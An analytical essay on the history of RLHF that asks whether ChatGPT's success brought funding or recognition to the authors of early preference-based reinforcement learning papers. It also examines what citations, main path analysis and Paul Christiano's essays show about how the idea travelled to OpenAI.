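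Akrour used the slides to criticise the scaled-up 2017 design, not to claim credit for RLHF. He described the design as a series of concessions: the algorithm picks clips from stored behaviour instead of producing the most informative ones, and it estimates its uncertainty from only three networks trained on the same data. The design also pooled the judgements of several contractors, which he thought defeated the purpose if the aim was to suit one particular user.

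Akrour says current deep PbRL methods need more than 500 human judgements, orders of magnitude more than the older methods that choose each question carefully. The comparison overstates the older methods' advantage, because they solved much smaller problems. But he thinks 500 judgements are probably too many for the farming task, which is a reason for his return to the topic that does not depend on ChatGPT.

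### Hüllermeier and the grant that mentions GPT

The best evidence of a gain due to the success of RLHF is a German grant. The Deutsche Forschungsgemeinschaft (DFG), the country's main public funder of research, has supported a project on RLHF since 2026. Hüllermeier coordinates it, according to a library record, RWTH Aachen's *Vertrauenswürdiges optimierendes Lernen aus menschlichem Feedback* (2026). In the project's abstract, DFG's *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the applicants wrote that the training of language models such as GPT had recently shown the approach's potential. They also proposed ways to reduce the risks that people had noticed as chatbots spread.

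The applicants used both the success and the problems of the industrial work to argue for funding an early author. The DFG might still have funded the project without that argument. Applicants often connect a proposal with whatever is prominent at the time, and Hüllermeier's group already specialised in measuring uncertainty.

The group had been working on RLHF for more than two years by then. In September 2023, Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues gave a talk in Turin, *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*, under the name of a Munich forum on robotics. The group's survey of RLHF followed in December. LMU Munich's repository also lists two papers from 2025, written with Weng and others, on choosing which comparisons to ask people to make.

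Hüllermeier's move to Munich is much weaker evidence. His LMU Munich biography, *Prof. Dr. Eyke Hüllermeier*, gives no date for it. He had already held professorships at Dortmund, Magdeburg, Marburg and Paderborn, and had directed a centre for smart systems at Paderborn since June 2015, according to Paderborn University's *Prof. Dr. Eyke Hüllermeier*. A researcher with this record could expect another good professorship even without ChatGPT.

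He also belongs to the Munich Center for Machine Learning (MCML), but preferences are a small part of his group's work there. MCML's *Research Group Eyke Hüllermeier* lists 45 publications for 2026, of which 14 mention uncertainty in their titles and two mention preferences or feedback.

His invited talks moved away from preferences, which is the opposite of what a ChatGPT effect would produce. Of the 13 talks his university biography lists for 2011 to 2015, seven had preferences in the title. None did from 2016 to 2023, and eight of the nine talks from 2021 to 2023 were about uncertainty. The list stops in 2023, so it would miss most invitations that ChatGPT could have prompted.

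### Who paid for the survey?

Kaufmann and colleagues acknowledged four sources of support for their survey of RLHF. Two were LMUexcellent, a university programme that the German federal government and Bavaria fund together, and the state's Hightech Agenda Bavaria. Their names suggest broad programmes, not grants for preference learning. The other two were the National Natural Science Foundation of China and a joint project funded by NetEase, a Chinese internet and games company.

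The Chinese support probably came through Weng, who works at Duke Kunshan University in China. The NetEase project is the only link to industry in the acknowledgements. It could count as a gain, but the acknowledgements don't give its date or subject. None of the money came from the labs that built RLHF.

### Fürnkranz, Sebag and Schoenauer

Fürnkranz's group at Darmstadt dissolved at the end of 2021, when he left for Linz in Austria, according to the Knowledge Engineering Group's *Projects*. This was before ChatGPT's release, so the group could not benefit from it. His 2025 papers in DBLP's *Johannes Fürnkranz* are about rule learning and simple scoring lists for decisions, and Hüllermeier co-wrote one of them. DFG's *Professor Dr. Johannes Fürnkranz* lists only completed grants, but this is weak evidence that his funding ended, because a professor in Austria would normally apply to Austrian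 or European funders.

Sebag's main honour, election to the French Academy of Technologies, came well before ChatGPT. SCAI, an AI centre at Sorbonne University, dates her membership to 2017, but her laboratory, LRI, announced the election in April 2018 in *Michèle Sebag was elected member of the French Academy of technology* (2018).

In a short memoir for Inria Alumni, Schoenauer wrote that he reached "DR0", the top grade of research director, in 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release, and retired in 2024. But he had held the grade below since 2008 and had been one of Inria's deputy scientific directors since 2019. LRI's *Marc Schoenauer* (2025) says he was in charge of AI in that post, though it gives 2020 as the starting year. Fifteen years in one grade and a senior management job explain the promotion better than a revival of his work on swarm robots.

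He has also moved closer to language models. DBLP lists a 2025 preprint of his on post-training, the stage of building a language model that includes RLHF. But its title is about privacy and generalisation guarantees, so it doesn't suggest that he has returned to preference learning.

### Prizes, laboratories and missing careers

A test-of-time award, which honours a paper for its lasting influence, would be the most direct recognition of the early work. We have not checked whether any of the eight papers has won one. Conferences typically give these awards about ten years after publication, so the papers from 2011 and 2012 would have come up in 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT could have influenced a jury. The two papers from 2014 and the one from 2016 would have had a better chance of benefiting from ChatGPT.

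The later careers of Wirth, Busa-Fekete and Wilson also remain untraced, as do any grants in EU and US databases. The other six work mainly at universities or public research institutes, or did until they retired. This does not show that the laboratories ignored the early authors. Akrour and Wirth were the most junior of the Paris and Darmstadt authors, and junior researchers are more likely than established professors to move to industry. A move by even one of the three untraced authors could therefore change this pattern.

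### Why it is hard to credit ChatGPT

The early authors attracted money and attention for preference learning long before it was famous. At the 2013 ECML/PKDD workshop, Hüllermeier and Fürnkranz gave the opening remarks and Sebag gave an invited talk. The same month, Sebag presented the Paris work in Reykjavik in *Robotic modelling of the teacher's values and mistakes* (2013) and referred to Symbrion, a European swarm-robotics project that ran from 2008 to 2013. In 2015, Wirth and Fürnkranz had a preference-learning project on Darmstadt's high-performance computer, with chess as one of the tests.

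Grants on preferences also form a longer series than the two recent ones suggest:

| Grant | Holder | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Learning by Pairwise Comparison for Problems with Structured Output Spaces | Fürnkranz's group | 2007–2012 |
| Reinforcement Learning with Qualitative Feedback | Fürnkranz and Hüllermeier | 2012–2015 |
| Online Preference Learning with Bandit Algorithms | Hüllermeier | Completed, dates not listed |
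| Preference-based Monte Carlo Tree Search | Fürnkranz | 2016–2019 |
| NeuRL | Akrour | 2024–2028 |
| Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback | Hüllermeier | From 2026 |

The DFG funded all of these except NeuRL. The undated grant appears in DFG's *Professor Dr. Eyke Hüllermeier*. The 2012 grant is the closest to the early papers. Fürnkranz's Knowledge Engineering Group announced it in *New DFG Project "Reinforcement Learning with Qualitative Feedback"* as three years of funding for learning from preferences between states and between actions.

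The dated German grants cover 2007 to 2019 almost without a break, and the next begins in 2026. ChatGPT may have helped to end this gap. These records list no sums for the older grants, so they can't show whether the early authors now receive more money than they used to.

AI funding has risen generally, which makes it hard to tell whether a grant is due to RLHF, just as the growth of the field makes it hard to tell whether citations are. In 2026 the DFG also announced support for AI research groups on subjects as far from RLHF as causality and the Higgs boson, so an AI professor in Munich could have won a new grant even if RLHF had never worked. Other grants that ChatGPT prompted may also still be on the way, since the new DFG project began more than three years after ChatGPT's release.

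The equivalent of control papers would be researchers of similar age and rank who worked on other branches of reinforcement learning around 2012. We found no comparison of their grants with those of the nine authors. Such a comparison could detect only a large difference because the group of authors is so small.

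## What can citations show about how ideas travelled?

Citations show that OpenAI knew of the early papers by 2017. They can't show whether RLHF would have developed without those papers, but other evidence suggests it probably would have. Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2017 paper, described a very similar method in essays that cite none of the early work, although the dates of those essays are uncertain.

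### From a reference to an influence

Idea flow is the actual passage of a method from one group's work into another's, whether or not anyone cites it. Using a citation as evidence of idea flow takes several steps. If paper B cites an older paper A, the argument runs:

1. B cites A, so B's authors knew of A.
2. They knew of A, so A shaped B.
3. A shaped B, so B would have been different without A.

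The first step is the most likely to hold, but it fails when someone copies a reference from another paper's list without reading the cited paper. Even when it holds, perhaps only one of nine authors knew A, and that author may have found it after the research was finished. The second step fails if the authors cite A only as background or to contrast it with their own method. The third fails if they would have learned the same thing elsewhere or worked it out themselves. If each step has an 80% chance of holding, assuming the steps before it hold, the whole argument has a 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, chance of holding.

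Christiano and colleagues discussed the Paris and Oregon experiments in detail in their 2017 paper, so there is no serious doubt that they knew the earlier work. It is less certain that they built on it. They wrote that their algorithm followed the same basic approach as two Paris papers, which could mean that they started from those papers or only that the methods are alike.

### Why authors cite

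Researchers who study why authors cite have two main ways to test the second step. They can read the passage around each citation and judge whether the paper depended on the cited work (an essential citation) or would be much the same without it (a perfunctory one). Or they can ask the citing authors how much a work influenced them, as Teplitskiy and colleagues did in a survey. These authors know things they left out of the paper, but they rely on memory and may not want to admit that they barely read a work. No percentages from either kind of study were available for this comparison, and an average over many papers would be a poor guide to five or six of them anyway.

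For a single paper, it is feasible to read the passage around each citation. The related-work section of Stiennon and colleagues lists 18 works on human feedback and on learning to rank. By a new count based on the introduction, related work and method sections, the project followed or built on only four of them. Two supplied the general approach, a book on learning to rank supplied the reward modelling, and a study of dialogue supplied the penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. The paper cites the other 14 as examples of related research.

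One of those 14 is the 2017 paper, which Stiennon and colleagues place in "a related line of research". Anyone classifying the citation by that wording would call it perfunctory, but Christiano led the 2020 team and has said that the work on language models continued the 2017 project. The wording around a citation can therefore understate an influence, perhaps most easily when authors build on their own work and see no need to explain the connection.

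### Citation without influence

Authors often add references after the research is done, because a reviewer asks for them or they find similar papers in a final search. Those references help readers, but the cited papers can't have affected the design.

In a fairly clear example from September 2019, *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, Böhm, Gao and colleagues learned a reward from human ratings of 2,500 summaries and used it to train systems that summarise news articles. The usual reward at the time was ROUGE, which scores the overlap in wording between a summary and a human-written one. Three people compared summaries of 20 articles from two versions of a system that rephrases the sentences it selects, one trained on each reward. The version trained on the learned reward got the higher rating for 75% of the articles and the one trained on ROUGE for 15%.

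Ziegler and colleagues finished a paper on the same idea in the same month as Böhm and colleagues, whose work they cited as "concurrent" but had not built on. A year later, Stiennon and colleagues wrote that they "follow the works of" both groups. But six of these nine authors had also worked on the 2019 OpenAI paper, so they had been using the general approach before they could have read about it in the other group's work. The word "follow" is therefore weak evidence that one method came from another, and so is the acknowledgement in the 2017 paper.

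Citations requested by reviewers are harder to detect. Many machine-learning authors post a preprint before the reviews arrive, so a reference that appears only in the later version may have come from a reviewer. A reference in the first version probably did not, unless another conference had already reviewed the paper. Anyone can compare the versions of the 2017 paper, but this has not yet been done.

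### Influence without citation

Ideas also travel through conversations, talks, textbooks and code, which rarely appear in reference lists. Christiano (2023) gave an example from OpenAI in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, posted on 25 January 2023, eight weeks after ChatGPT's release. In 2017 he considered testing the method on feedback from an algorithm, as most early papers had done. His manager, Dario Amodei, convinced him that real human feedback would be more compelling. Amodei's advice led to one of the clearest differences between the 2017 paper and its predecessors.

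Failed projects can also shape later ones without leaving a paper to cite. In mid-2017, Christiano and his colleague Alec Radford tried the method on a language model built with LSTMs, an older type of neural network. The results did not look promising enough to justify scaling it up.

Papers can reuse even a mathematical formula without citing its source. Böhm and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry formula to turn ratings into comparisons but did not cite Bradley and Terry's 1952 paper. Three of them had cited it for the same formula a year earlier, so they knew the source. This looks like another case of obliteration by incorporation.

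Acknowledgements, which citation databases do not count, fill some of these gaps. Stiennon and colleagues thanked Geoffrey Irving, who had led OpenAI's earlier work on language models, for guidance and "inspiring conversations".

### A second method called *APRIL*

In 2018, three researchers at the Technical University of Darmstadt combined comparisons, a learned ranking and reinforcement learning to summarise text. OpenAI's summarisation paper appeared two years later. The two papers are similar enough to be a useful test of what readers can infer from a missing citation.

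Gao, Meyer and Gurevych (2018), in *APRIL*, summarised a set of news articles by selecting sentences from them. Their program shows a user two candidate summaries and asks which is better. It fits a Bradley-Terry model to the answers and uses it to rank the candidates. The reward for a summary y is the share of candidates that it beats:

r(y) = (number of candidates ranked below y) / (number of all candidates).

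A reinforcement learning agent then learns to build summaries with a high r. The user is no longer needed because the ranking can supply as many rewards as the agent needs. In simulations, this method generally did at least as well with ten comparisons as an older preference-based method did with 100. The older method used each comparison for a single update and then discarded it.

Seven people also judged summaries on three topics, and all preferred the new method's summary every time. However, the training comparisons came from a simulated user that never made mistakes.

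| | Gao and colleagues, 2018 | Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of comparisons | Simulated users | Hired people |
| Number of comparisons | 10 or 100 per set of articles | About 65,000 in total |
| Model fitted to them | Weighted sum of 200 text features | Neural network with up to 6.7 billion parameters |
| Reward | Position in a ranking | Predicted score |
| Output | Sentences selected from the articles | Newly written summaries |
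| Reuse | Starts again for each set of articles | One trained model handles new texts |

Stiennon and colleagues did not cite the 2018 paper, but they cited two later papers from the same Darmstadt laboratory, including the one by Böhm and colleagues. Ziegler and colleagues had also cited a 2019 paper by the same three Darmstadt authors on the same task. So some members of the OpenAI team knew of this line of work, and the missing citation doesn't show that they were unaware of the 2018 method.

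Even a citation would have shown only that at least one OpenAI author had come across the paper by 2020, not that the team took anything from it.

A common source explains the similarity better than borrowing does. Gao and colleagues cited the 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues as an example of PbRL, so part of the idea may have travelled from OpenAI to Darmstadt. Christiano also recalled that he had meant to finish a version with language models in the first half of 2018. If he remembered correctly, the plan predated the 2018 paper, so the paper couldn't have prompted it. The Darmstadt group could still have influenced later details.

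Two early methods share the name *APRIL*, and citations can't show whether the second took it from the first. Akrour and colleagues used the name for their 2012 method, and Gao and colleagues formed it from "Active Preference ReInforcement Learning" in 2018. The 2018 paper cites none of Akrour's first-author papers, although he was working at the same university. Gao and colleagues did cite the 2017 survey that he co-wrote, and they thanked Fürnkranz and Wirth for comments. They may have half-remembered the name, or the match could be a coincidence, since the words readily form the acronym. They could probably settle the question if asked.

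### Following paths through a citation network

Main path analysis looks for the most important route through a whole set of papers instead of judging one citation at a time. One draws an arrow from each cited paper to each paper that cites it. The weight of an arrow from u to v is the number of complete routes, from the oldest paper to the newest, that use it:

weight(u → v) = (routes from the oldest paper to u) × (routes from v to the newest paper).

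The main path is the route whose arrows have the largest total weight.

Six of the papers discussed so far serve as a small example. The first is the 2016 paper by Wirth and colleagues, one of the eight early papers. The table lists only citations among the six, and the weights that follow are new calculations.

| Paper | Cites |
|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | Wirth 2016 |
| Gao and colleagues, 2018 | Wirth 2016, Christiano 2017 |
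| Böhm and colleagues, 2019 | Gao 2018 |
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | Christiano 2017, Böhm 2019 |
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | Christiano 2017, Böhm 2019, Ziegler 2019 |

Six routes lead from the 2016 paper to the 2020 one. The main path passes through every paper:

The citation path runs from Wirth through Christiano, Gao, Böhm and Ziegler to Stiennon. Its five links have weights of 4, 2, 4, 2 and 3, for a total of 15.

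The route that skips the Gao and Böhm papers has a weight of only 8. If the main path showed how the method actually travelled, the method would have gone from OpenAI to Darmstadt and returned to OpenAI in 2019.

That history is almost certainly wrong. Christiano and Amodei worked on both the 2017 and 2019 OpenAI papers, so they could have carried the method from one to the other themselves, and Ziegler and colleagues described the work by Böhm and colleagues as concurrent. Even without that citation, the heaviest route still goes from Christiano through Gao and Böhm to Stiennon (weight 8, against 5 for the route through Ziegler), although Stiennon and colleagues wrote that their work was most similar to that of Ziegler and colleagues. The calculation treats every reference alike and tends to favour long chains.

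A network of several thousand papers would depend less on any one reference. It could show whether the early papers connect to today's RLHF literature mainly through the 2017 paper or also through the 2017 survey and robotics. But it would still show only which papers cite which. Finding out whether ideas travelled the same way would take the kind of reading and testimony that corrected the small example.

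### What Christiano has said about his sources

In his 2023 account, Christiano traced his involvement in RLHF to a post he wrote in 2015. He named the colleagues who helped and the decisions they made, but no academic source for the idea. The omission is weak evidence about where the idea came from, because he was writing to defend the value of the research and had already credited the early papers in 2017.

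Two of his older essays give more detail. In *Efficient feedback*, on the website Arbital, he imagined training a system to answer questions. People would rate its answers, and a second system, the evaluator, would learn to predict those ratings. The evaluator's predictions would then be used to train the first system. He called this "a very straightforward approach" but suspected it would be challenging to make it work well. He wasn't sure whether the evaluator should predict scores or comparisons.

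In *Optimizing with comparisons*, on the same site, he argued for comparisons. When he imagined being the rater, scoring one action felt very hard because he often had no absolute sense of how good an option was, but choosing between two felt much easier. He then proposed learning to predict which of two outputs a person would prefer and using the predictions to train a system, which he considered the most important application of the idea. This is the core of RLHF, and he presented it as a small change to existing training methods.

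Neither essay mentions PbRL. The section of *Efficient feedback* on existing research discusses other branches of machine learning, mainly active learning, which studies how to choose the most informative questions. In *Optimizing with comparisons*, Christiano suggested an evolutionary search that scores each candidate by comparing it with others in the population. Busa-Fekete and colleagues had published an evolutionary search based on pairwise comparisons in 2014. Their paper would have been an obvious one to mention if Christiano had known it.

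The essays therefore suggest that he worked out the idea on his own, but the copies on Arbital have no dates. Dated originals would help only a little, because seven of the eight early papers appeared by 2014, before his first post on the subject. A date of 2015 would rule out only the 2016 paper as an influence. Dated drafts, reading notes or emails showing when he first read the Paris papers would be much better evidence, and someone could also ask him.

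### Shared staff and code

Researchers who move to another group can take a method with them without anyone citing a paper. No early author is known to have moved to OpenAI, but the careers of three have not been traced. If one of the three worked at a laboratory before 2017, the case for direct influence would be considerably stronger.

The method probably spread between companies as staff moved. In the comments on Christiano's post, a critic called Anthropic a poor example of independent adoption of RLHF because much of its staff had come from OpenAI.

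Shared code can leave even clearer traces, such as copied comments or the same unusual variable names. Gao and colleagues released their code in 2018, and Ziegler and colleagues released part of theirs in 2019, so the released code can be compared. A match would be strong evidence of borrowing, but finding none would be only weak evidence against it, because OpenAI's large neural networks needed different software.

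### Would RLHF have arisen without the early papers?

There is a good case that the laboratories scaled up an academic idea. The 2017 method kept the 2011 loop and used short clips like the Oregon group's snippets, and Christiano and colleagues presented scaling as their main contribution. On this view, the early authors deserve credit for the invention regardless of what happened later.

The opposing argument is that the hard part was making the idea work on difficult problems. Christiano and colleagues reported that their system learned behaviours "considerably more complex" than any previously learned from human feedback, with people giving feedback on less than 1% of its interactions with the environment.

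OpenAI's failed attempt supports this second case. In 2017 OpenAI had the idea, the people and a method that worked for games, but its LSTM prototype gave disappointing results. The project succeeded in 2019 with GPT-2, a much stronger language model built on the transformer. The better model was probably the main reason, but OpenAI had also assembled a larger team and built new infrastructure, so the comparison doesn't isolate the model's effect.

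Comparison learning also seems easy to reinvent. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, the Paris and German groups introduced PbRL independently in 2011. Ziegler and colleagues found in early experiments that people struggled to give consistent numerical scores, which gave them a practical reason to use comparisons even without the earlier literature. Much of the theory was also old. Lambert's lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, from his course on RLHF, lists a 1947 theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern among the method's roots. They proved that if a person's preferences satisfy a few conditions, such as never being circular, a single numerical scale can represent them. In 2015, anyone could have used this theorem to justify learning a score from choices, and the Bradley-Terry model as the formula for doing it.

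Even an idea that is easy to think of can seem impractical, however. Christiano recalled that before 2017 most machine-learning researchers he spoke to considered human judgements too expensive to train on. The early preference-learning papers had published evidence that the approach could work, but on problems so small that it apparently persuaded few people outside their field. If these papers gave OpenAI the confidence to try, they mattered even if Christiano already had the idea. But nothing he has written suggests that they did, and he and his co-authors had doubts about the Oregon method in 2017.

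In his 2023 post, Christiano also argued that as RLHF became more important, it became "increasingly overdetermined" that someone would develop it. In the comments, he added that he was "pretty skeptical that no one else would do RLHF". He thought John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, would have arrived at RLHF or something equally good.

His critic objected that no other laboratory focused on making AI more capable had set up RLHF by then, except Anthropic, which had former OpenAI staff. The critic also argued that Schulman was not an independent case because he shared Christiano's concern with safety, and that teams at organisations without ties to Christiano would have been better evidence.

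The work of Böhm and colleagues partly meets that demand. Their university group, which had no apparent ties to OpenAI, trained a summarising system on a learned model of human judgement in the same month as OpenAI did. The group used existing ratings and did not cite the 2017 paper. But three of its members had cited that paper the year before, so they were not fully independent of Christiano's work. They also had colleagues at Darmstadt who had helped to found PbRL.

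Christiano and his critic were discussing a world without OpenAI's RLHF team, but the question here is about a world without the early papers. Other groups might have replaced OpenAI by drawing on those same papers. So even if Christiano is right that he was replaceable, it doesn't follow that the early authors were equally so. Better evidence that they weren't necessary is that the idea is simple and many people seem to have reached it by different routes.

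ChatGPT may not have needed RLHF. Christiano thought that ordinary supervised training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect, and that ChatGPT's impact came mostly from its conversational design and easy access. The critic disagreed and later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved much worse and which an outsider guessed had been trained without RLHF. A guess about one product isn't conclusive. If Christiano is right, the early papers were even less necessary to ChatGPT's success than to RLHF.

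Publishing an idea can help others reach it sooner, even if they would have found it anyway. The early papers might have saved OpenAI some weeks of design work in 2017, for example by suggesting short clips or showing which queries to avoid. Christiano's team could roughly estimate the time saved, but their published accounts do not include an estimate.
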